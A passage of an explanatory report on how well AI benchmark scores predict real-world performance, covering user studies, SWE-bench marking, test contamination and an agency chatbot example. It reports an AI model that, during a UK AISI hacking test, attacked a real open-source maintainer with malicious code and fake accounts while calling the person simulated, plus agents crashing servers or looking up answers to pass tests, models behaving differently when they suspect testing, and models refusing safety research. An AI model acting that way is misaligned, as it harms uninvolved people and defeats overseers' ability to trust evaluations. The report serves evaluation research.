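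The study also casts doubt on the idea that rankings transfer even when scores don't. Tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, a lead of about 16 points. With real users, the reported test statistics imply that the groups using each model scored within about two points of the control group, so the lead almost disappeared.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far stronger. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, as a doctor would. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The participants were also acting out a scenario, so they lacked the worry and first-hand knowledge of someone who is really ill.

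A benefits chatbot depends on its users in the same way, since a claimant may not know that a partner's savings matter. The agency could copy the design on a small scale by giving volunteers invented circumstances, letting them use the website, and scoring what they conclude they are entitled to. About 385 separate conversations would give a 95% interval of at most ±5 percentage points. If volunteers reached the right conclusion 60% of the time, the 88% would apply to the chatbot's answers to well-put questions. Improving how the chatbot asks for information would then help the agency more than buying a model with a higher score.

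### Code that passes the tests

Automatic marking can create a similar gap in software. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs, counts a model's change as a success if the code then passes a set of automated tests. Project maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, apply a broader standard. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them, and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Sometimes the reason was poor style, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

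The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so human judgement is a noisy standard too. After an adjustment for this, success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated tests.

The comparison doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular fix, and such tests can reject other valid solutions.

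The software around the model also affects results, as Epoch AI's scaffold comparisons showed. The difference was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The model can therefore reach 100% with suitable support, but a customer who uses it in an ordinary product has no reason to expect that score.

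### A model's judgement and its actions

The gaps described so far concern ability. Safety tests have another weakness, because a model may correctly say what it should do and then do something else.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK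 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the institute to find out why. Their method relies on compaction. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, software replaces the earlier work with a summary, and the model carries on from there. The investigators proceeded as follows:

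1. They took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program made up the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet.
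4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still attacked, and did so in every observed run with all 16 additions. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Plain orders therefore had a large effect, while facts about the target had none. Even so, 3 attacks in 25 runs after an explicit prohibition is a bad result.

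A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 what is acceptable would have recorded mostly good answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lack the information about its training needed to confirm this. They also found that the further Mythos 5 had got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The same question can therefore get different answers early and late in a task.

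### Two tests of the same behaviour

The investigators also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could launch this sort of attack on an outsider, and tested eight models on them. The table compares the results with those from the replay.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios | Main reason in its written reasoning for holding back | In the replay of the incident |
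|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Continued the attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Excluded |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Often continued |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Often continued |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Often continued |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Often continued |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Often continued |
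| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Did not attack |

Five models with rates of 8% or less in the scenarios often continued the attack in the replay, most likely because the two tests start at different points. The scenarios begin after some failed attempts at the assigned task, so the model has to think of the attack on its own. The replay begins with an attack already under way, and a model that would rarely start an attack may still continue one.

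GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account. It may not score zero in a setting with fewer obstacles, and the replay, which starts past many of them, supports that suspicion.

A single model's misbehaviour rate also varies widely with the setup. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of the original runs and 60% of the simulated scenarios. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, the model started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These figures use somewhat different definitions of misbehaviour, but most of the variation probably comes from the situations the model was in. An overall misbehaviour rate for Mythos 5 is not meaningful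 unless the situations are specified.

All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how far it applies elsewhere. An earlier study at the same institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested four models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging research. However, two of the four often refused safety research tasks, and when a model refuses, testers can't observe how it would have done the work.

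The agency's 300 questions all open a fresh conversation. It could also write tests that start partway through a conversation, after the chatbot has made a mistake such as assuming that the claimant lives alone, and check whether the chatbot corrects itself when a later message mentions a husband.

### When a model suspects a test

Some models noticed that the scenarios were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in the real world, in which case the test overstates the danger. The other kind, usually called evaluation awareness, is the belief that someone is checking the model's conduct. It may lead the model to behave better than usual, in which case the test understates the danger.

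GPT-6 Astra was the clearest example of the first kind. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. This makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, and the investigators left the model out of the replay.

Later Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they respect the limits they have been given) much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The investigators therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

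Some arithmetic shows how much evaluation awareness would have to explain. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, b its attack rate in those runs, and a its attack rate in the others. Then:

observed rate = s × b + (1 − s) × a

If Opus 5 never attacked when it suspected a test (b = 0) and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5 (a = 60%), it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs to produce the observed 1%. If it suspected a test in 80% of runs, and still never attacked in those, its attack rate in the remaining runs would be 5%, far below 60% but five times the observed rate. Testers can't read the share of runs in which a model suspects a test (s) from the transcripts, because it may suspect one without writing it down. The runs that arouse suspicion may also differ from the others in ways that affect behaviour.

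I would be wary of reading much into either extreme.

Opus 5 often continued the attack in the replay, which is a reason to doubt that alignment improved as much as the fall from 60% to 1% implies. Opus 5.5 did not continue it, but the investigators think this may be partly because it was more aware of being tested.

The replay also produced a null result about the first kind of suspicion. As evidence increased that the people Mythos 5 was attacking were real, its answers to direct questions changed but its attack rate did not. During the incident, the model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so an obvious explanation is that it attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. If so, attacks should have become rarer as the evidence increased.

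Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they saw a model use favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file.

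Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour when a model's output describes the situation as a possible test. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the output describes everything as unreal. The incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 described real people as unreal. Evaluators could directly measure how suspicion of a test affects behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without cues that suggest a test, assigned at random, and comparing the results.

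The agency has less reason to worry about a chatbot that behaves well only when observed, but the chatbot may still answer neat, complete exam questions more carefully than hurried messages with spelling mistakes. To check this, the agency could rewrite a random half of its questions in the style of real claimants and compare the answers to the two halves.

### English results and Spanish users

The agency's quickest way to test Spanish is to translate its English questions. This isolates the effect of language because nothing else about the questions changes. But these are still the questions English speakers ask, and Spanish-speaking claimants may ask more often about residence rules, foreign documents or work in another country. They may also use the English name of a benefit in a Spanish sentence, or an everyday term that official leaflets don't use.

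To separate these effects, the agency needs questions from both groups, each in both languages. The figures here are invented:

| Source of the questions | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking claimants | 88% | 84% |
| Spanish-speaking claimants | 80% | 73% |

The translated test would show a drop of 4 points, from 88% to 84%, but the service Spanish speakers actually get is 15 points worse than what English speakers get. Of those 15 points, 8 come from the subjects Spanish speakers ask about, which are harder even in English, and 7 come from the language. The agency might address the 8 points by adding guidance on residence rules to the chatbot's database, and the 7 by choosing a model with better Spanish.

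A model can also get local facts wrong when the language stays the same. In one conversation that Bean and colleagues studied, a chatbot recommended a partial US phone number and then Australia's emergency number to a participant in the UK. A translated test can miss errors like this if the translator adapts the question but leaves the reference answer unchanged.

The marking needs its own check, since a judge model may be worse at Spanish than at English. Let a be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Then:

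measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Three invented cases show how far this can mislead:

| | True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 98% | 10% | 84.8% |
| Spanish, unreliable judge | 85% | 90% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Spanish, lenient judge | 75% | 98% | 50% | 86.0% |

In the second row, the chatbot is as good in Spanish as in English, but the test shows a 5-point gap. In the third, the chatbot is 10 points worse in Spanish, but the test shows Spanish slightly ahead. The lenient judge is more dangerous because people are less likely to investigate a good score.

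To estimate s and f, bilingual benefits advisers can mark a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. f is harder to estimate because wrong answers are scarce. If 15% of answers are wrong, a sample of 200 contains about 30 wrong ones, and an estimate of f = 20% would have a margin of error of roughly ±14 percentage points. With only 300 answers in each language, the agency might as well have the advisers mark all of them, and use the judge model in later rounds, once they know how it errs.

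As in the September retest, new base questions would add more precision than new wordings of the old ones. Spanish-speaking claimants or the staff who advise them could write another fifty.

### Predicting results from what a task demands

If every change of task or user needed its own test, assessment would never end. The ratings that explained the spread in mathematics scores offer the best case that testers can predict some results without running a new test. The method of Zhou and colleagues has four steps:

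1. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales, following written descriptions of every level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. The model under assessment answers 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand. The curve yields an ability level, which is roughly the demand at which the model gets half the questions right.
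4. A simple statistical program learns from the ratings and results to estimate the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly.

People can check the ratings, which is an advantage over methods that work from patterns in the text. Five human raters applied the same descriptions to a sample of questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with theirs, on an index where 1 is perfect.

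The researchers tried the method on 15 models and judged the predictions by two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second, calibration error, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If the program gives a group of questions an 80% chance and the model gets 76% of them right, the error for that group is 0.04.

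| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The method kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing on new tasks, and about three-quarters on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions matched it on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. The average score on a benchmark, which most assessments publish, has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, because it predicts the same chance of success for every question.

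The agency needs good calibration to estimate overall accuracy on a new set of questions, and an estimate that is off by about 4 points would still be useful. It needs a good AUROC to decide which questions to pass to a human adviser. With an AUROC of 0.75, the program would put one in four pairs of questions in the wrong order, and many bad answers would not reach an adviser.

Zhou and colleagues reported in the 2025 preprint of the study that prediction got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1. Current models are far more capable, so the scales need harder questions before they can be of much use in identifying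 where those models fail.

The new benchmarks also had complete questions and fixed answers. None of the 18 scales covers the language of a question, so the agency can't use the ratings to predict how much worse the chatbot will be in Spanish. The ratings measure whether a model can do a task, not whether it will stay within its limits while doing it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for safety.

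The ratings would probably help the agency most in choosing what to test. It could rate a few thousand real questions from the website, compare them with its original 50, and write new test questions for the combinations of demands that the original 50 did not cover.

Bean and colleagues could not have predicted their participants' difficulties from ratings of the medical scenarios, because the models could answer the scenarios as the doctors wrote them. Ratings of the messages that participants typed might have revealed some of the missing information, but not that participants would then overlook the right suggestion.

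## Test questions the model has already seen

The chatbot may have trained on the 20 public benchmark questions in the test, and the 88% total doesn't show how much familiarity with them raised the score. New questions would help the agency with this problem too.

### How a model gets to see the test

Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, and most popular benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. A model may see a test question in training as an exact copy, a translation, a paraphrase or a worked solution on a blog. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, also mentions datasets derived from benchmarks. Software that removes only exact copies from the training text can miss all the other forms.

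A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test without using any of its questions. The developer may be trying to raise the score, or may buy thousands of practice problems because it wants a model that is good at school mathematics.

Even a secret test can leak information through its scores. A developer who never sees the questions can still get an inflated score by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 88%. On 300 questions the standard error is 1.9 points, so the highest of the 20 scores would be about 3.5 points too high on average if the versions' errors were unrelated. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one model share many errors.

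Agents with web access can find answers during the test itself. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the US standards centre, described several cases after using an AI tool to search the centre's old test transcripts. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents searched the web for walkthroughs and for the "flags", the strings that prove someone has solved a challenge. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents looked up or installed later versions of the code.

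These lookups led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified ones. Hamin and Edelman distinguish them from grader gaming, in which an agent exploits a weakness in the scoring. On one internal hacking benchmark, agents succeeded in at least 4.8% of transcripts by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Successes from lookups are too rare to change an average score much, but they can matter in a test for dangerous abilities, where a single success may change the conclusion.

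Looking up an existing fix online is a problem for the test because most new bugs have no published fix, though a programmer might be glad if an agent found one. Testers can block web access, but then they measure an agent that customers may never use.

### Remembering an answer and being practised at a format

A model that remembers the answer to a test question gains a mark on that question and perhaps on close variants, but practice with the format may raise its score on every question of that type, including unpublished ones. The model may have learned how to lay out its answer, or which steps such problems usually need.

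A tester can detect remembered answers by asking new questions in the old format. Practice with that format helps the model on the new questions too, so to detect the advantage from practice, the tester has to change the format, for example by rewriting a multiple-choice question as a message from a worried claimant.

A model that has worked through thousands of arithmetic problems may be better at arithmetic as a result, and even a remembered answer can be useful. If the chatbot learned the savings limit for a benefit from a benchmark, a claimant who asks about that limit gets the right answer. But its success on that question is poor evidence of how well it will answer others, and the remembered figure may be wrong after the rates change in April.

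### How much scores rise

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Much as others had done with ImageNet, they rebuilt GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that had been public since 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and called the result GSM1k.

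They also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems in GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models with large drops could still solve many new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, for example, but it got more than half of them right.

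Memorisation explained only part of the drop. Models that predicted the text of GSM8K better tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate, with notable exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it wasn't especially good at predicting the GSM8K text. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training text but showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

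A gap between old and new questions can't separate these causes. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, therefore exposed models to answers deliberately and measured the result:

1. Singh generated 2,048 tasks, each a database query or short Python program with one value missing and four candidates to fill it. An invented private registry determined the right value, so nobody could work it out from the task.
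2. Software ran all four candidates to confirm that exactly one gave the correct output.
3. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the other half.
4. For each task, Singh compared the copy that had seen the answer with the copy that hadn't.

Both copies attempt the same task and had the same amount of extra training, so a difference in difficulty or amount of training can't explain the result. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing among four values. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose with exposure.

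| Model and type of task | Original wording | Reworded | Restructured, with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The 95% interval excluded zero in all 12 cases. Rewording a question made almost no difference, so paraphrasing a public benchmark may not remove the advantage.

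The rises may look small for answers that each appeared 64 times in the extra training. If a model either recalls an answer or guesses among four, rises of 3.2 and 10.7 points mean that it recalled about 4% and 14% of the answers (the rise divided by 0.75). These amounts depend partly on settings Singh chose, such as the randomness of the replies and the strength of the extra training. Singh also trained each copy only once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

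LeakScale measures only recall. On a real benchmark, a model can work out many answers, so exposure adds nothing on questions it would have got right anyway, but exposure may also teach a method that helps on other questions. The experiment is good evidence that exposure can raise scores by itself, but its result can't be subtracted from a published score as a correction. The effect more than tripled between Mistral and Gemma on the same database queries.

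### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from public software projects, so the bugs and their fixes were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty marking and contamination as the reasons.

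To check the marking, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some automated tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for features that weren't part of the described task.

That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were impossible to solve from the description alone, the highest score possible without having seen the answers would be about 84%, or lower if the other 362 problems contain similar faults. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for genuine improvement.

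Contamination can let a model solve tasks whose descriptions omit something the marking requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, a detail from the project's later history. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, though OpenAI doesn't establish that the model solved all of them through recall.

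OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini gave the exact change to a line of code when asked for a task by its identifier. GPT-5 had been given the correct fix and could have hinted at it, so OpenAI had another model check for hints. The results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised each model's score.

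Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. In February OpenAI recommended the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Those questions are also public, so contamination may grow with time.

### How testers look for contamination

Anyone with the training data can search it for the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical passages and near-duplicates, then assessed whether tasks with different wording were the same in substance. A search for identical passages alone would miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't run these checks because developers keep most training data private.

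Searching the web instead shows only that a question was available online. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% of them. They also hid a word or a wrong answer option in the same questions and asked six models to restore it, which flagged 72.5% on average. Neither figure reliably measures contamination. A good language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the second method probably flags many questions that were not in the model's training data. The study's accuracy figures also look wrong, since it reports 29% for DeepSeek-R1 and 53% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini on the same questions.

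**Published order.** A model trained on a benchmark file may assign a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. To check, a tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole list in the published order and in 999 random shuffles, then rank the results. If the published order has the fifth-highest probability of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.005. The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary. If it is, then for a model that wasn't trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank, so the rate of false alarms is known exactly. But the test needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't return. It will also miss a model that was trained on the questions in a different order, or one at a time from scattered web pages.

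**Altered questions.** A model that has memorised a question may do worse when the tester rewords it, but the new wording may simply be harder. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, even models known not to have seen the questions scored about 21 points lower after rewording. LeakScale also shows that a model can keep the advantage of having seen the original questions when they are reworded. In that case, comparing its scores on the two wordings won't reveal that it saw the originals.

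Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for the opposite pattern, in which damaging a question raises the score. They had between one and nine copies of a model each delete part of a question, reword it and add irrelevant text. Another copy of the model then answered from the combined results. They assumed that damaged questions shouldn't produce better answers than a faithful copy of the question unless they trigger memories. With eight damaged versions, 10 of 12 models scored higher than they did with one faithful copy.

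The evidence for contamination here is weak. Eight copies with different deletions may together contain the whole question, and several rewordings can help a model understand it. With a single damaged copy, only 5 of the 12 models did better. The test used only 100 questions, and each model had one baseline score for all nine comparisons, so a baseline that was low by chance would make several comparisons look suspicious.

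GSM1k is the leading example of testing models on fresh questions. This approach needs no access to training data or token probabilities, and it measures how far accuracy drops on new questions, which matters more to most users than whether the model saw a particular question. It takes a lot of work, because the new questions have to be written, checked and matched for difficulty with the originals. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and kept 1,205.

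### Training that hides the signs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had contaminated. They trained the models on half the questions in each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then checked whether the methods could distinguish those questions from the rest.

Most of these methods use a model's confidence as a clue, since models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the leaked questions with worked solutions. They then trained it on clean problems using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. Detection scores in the table run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

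| | After the leak | After short further training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra accuracy compared with a clean model | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Best detection method | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Average of three methods that use only the model's own probabilities | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The 5.0 points come from comparing the contaminated model with a clean one that had the same reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points, but their clean model had no reinforcement learning. In either comparison, the contaminated model kept much of its advantage while the evidence for it weakened. After a longer run of 156 steps, the three methods in the last row performed close to chance.

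The researchers trace the effect to clipping, a standard rule that limits how much any one attempt can change the model. With clipping, the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on leaked ones. One detector's score fell by 14 points out of 100 with clipping, but by only 2 when they removed it. Further fine-tuning on clean examples, which doesn't use clipping, also failed to hide the leak.

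In another experiment, the researchers leaked the questions at the end of training to four models that could already reason at length. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points. The best detector from the first experiment now scored between 0.52 and 0.66, because the models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark they hadn't seen. Their probabilities therefore did little to show whether a model had memorised a question or had only practised on similar ones.

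These models had 7 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models. But reinforcement learning is now a normal part of training, so developers may hide contamination without meaning to. A clean result from a method that depends on confidence is therefore weak evidence that a modern reasoning model hasn't seen the test questions. Wang and colleagues want developers to release versions from earlier stages of training, when contamination is easier to detect.

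### Whether contamination changes rankings

If exposure raises every model's score by the same amount, a buyer who only wants the best model can still rely on the ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this with published answers from 47 public models on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3). They ranked the models on the original questions and again on paraphrases.

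The models' rankings on the original questions and on the paraphrases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement. No model moved by more than three places. When newly written questions replaced the paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions in both comparisons. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, where it scored 16 points higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases and 6 points higher than on the new questions.

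Xiao and Cheng checked that the method could detect contamination by testing it on 74 other models, all versions of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had fine-tuned in known ways. Most had trained on leaked test questions, and some were clean controls. Models trained on the original questions scored about 19 points higher on them than on paraphrases, on average. When Xiao and Cheng added such models to the GSM8K ranking and replaced the original questions with paraphrases, one model fell 17 places and another fell 10. The evidence that the method doesn't flag clean models is weaker, because the main calibration results include only two clean controls.

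The study's results for the public models support the second half of its title better than the first. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect an advantage all the models share, because it compares each model with the others. The evidence for general inflation comes from models they deliberately contaminated and from earlier research.

Comparing a question with its paraphrase also can't show whether a model has practised the question format, because that practice helps with both versions. This may explain why GSM1k revealed problems in whole families of models, while the later study found only one clear case on GSM8K. Both results are consistent with the earlier finding that unequal practice distorts comparisons between models.

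The study has other limits. Its 47 models all date from 2024 or earlier and have public weights, and none went through the long reinforcement learning used to train current reasoning models. The models also range from weak to strong, and a high correlation over such a range is weak evidence about the order of close rivals. A move of three places is trivial for the model in 30th position, but it may change which product a buyer picks from the top four. If a chatbot leads by 3 points but its score is inflated by 8, as some were on GSM8K, its lead is false.

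Inflation that affects every chatbot equally matters more if the agency requires at least 85% accuracy. Suppose three chatbots score 88%, 84% and 80%, with each score inflated by 6 points. The ranking is correct, but the winner's true accuracy is 82%, so none of the three meets the requirement. The agency could still use the ranking to decide which chatbot to test first with its own questions.

### Private tests and renewed tests

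A private test keeps its questions out of training data. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme of private tests called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. NIST (2026) hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually but started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and testing is due to begin in August.

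The programme removes only one source of error. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Reviewers discovered the faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks and the tests. NIST protects the data it receives as controlled information, so outsiders can't inspect it and have to rely on NIST and the data provider to catch such faults. A developer that writes its own private test asks for even more trust, because it has an interest in the result. One compromise is to let independent reviewers inspect a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement, then retire that sample and publish it.

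Zhang and colleagues delayed publishing GSM1k. They promised to release it once three unrelated open models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 if that came first. By then the test would not be much use for new models, and outsiders could check the questions. They also had to send the questions to commercial providers through APIs. They thought providers typically don't train on such requests, but held back some extra problems in case they were wrong.

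Some tests regularly replace their questions. LiveBench uses recently published material, and other tests generate new versions of a problem by changing the numbers. Changing numbers is easy, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it covers only a small part of the possible problems. Replacing the questions entirely gives better coverage but makes it harder to compare results over time, since this month's questions may be easier than last month's. Testers can repeat some old questions in each round to help compare rounds, though models may have trained on those questions by then.

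### The agency's two scores

The agency can start by splitting its invented March result by the source of the questions:

| Source | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 public base questions | 120 | 114 | 95.0% |
| 30 new base questions | 180 | 150 | 83.3% |
| All 50 | 300 | 264 | 88.0% |

The gap is 11.7 points. If the answers were independent, its 95% interval would be about ±6.7 points. But each base question appears in six wordings. If this triples the variance, as it did in the worst of Kaplan's comparisons, the interval widens to ±11.6 points, and the true gap could be anything from almost zero to about 23 points.

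Even a real gap might be due entirely to difficulty rather than contamination. Suppose, as before, that the chatbot gets 95% of simple look-ups right and 60% of questions that combine several facts. If the 20 public questions are all look-ups, and the 30 new ones consist of 20 look-ups and 10 combined questions, its expected scores are 95% on the public questions and 83.3% on the new ones.

To tell the two explanations apart, the agency could write a new question to match each public one, covering the same benefit and requiring the same number of facts to be combined, but describing different circumstances. Benefits advisers could answer both sets to check that they are equally hard. If the chatbot still did much better on the public questions, contamination would be the more likely cause. The agency could also try both of its original sets on a model that finished training before the benchmark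 appeared. If that model showed a similar gap, difficulty would be the better explanation, though an older and weaker model may struggle more with hard questions.

Comparing the published wording with the five rewordings would take less work, but there are only 20 such questions, and LeakScale suggests that a remembered answer may survive rewording.

Until it knows more, the agency should base its decision on the new questions, weighted by the mix of questions on the website. If the minimum is 85%, this could change the outcome, because 88% passes and 83.3% doesn't. However, 30 base questions are too few to show whether the chatbot's true score is above or below 85%.

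The split also helps with the September retest. If the total rises from 88% to 92%, the chatbot has given 12 more correct answers. It missed only six of the public questions in March, so at least six of the 12 must come from the agency's own questions. But the March test sent those questions through the provider's API, and a model released since then could have been trained on them. The agency can guard against this by writing some extra questions now and not sending them to any provider until September.

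## Rare failures that a small sample misses

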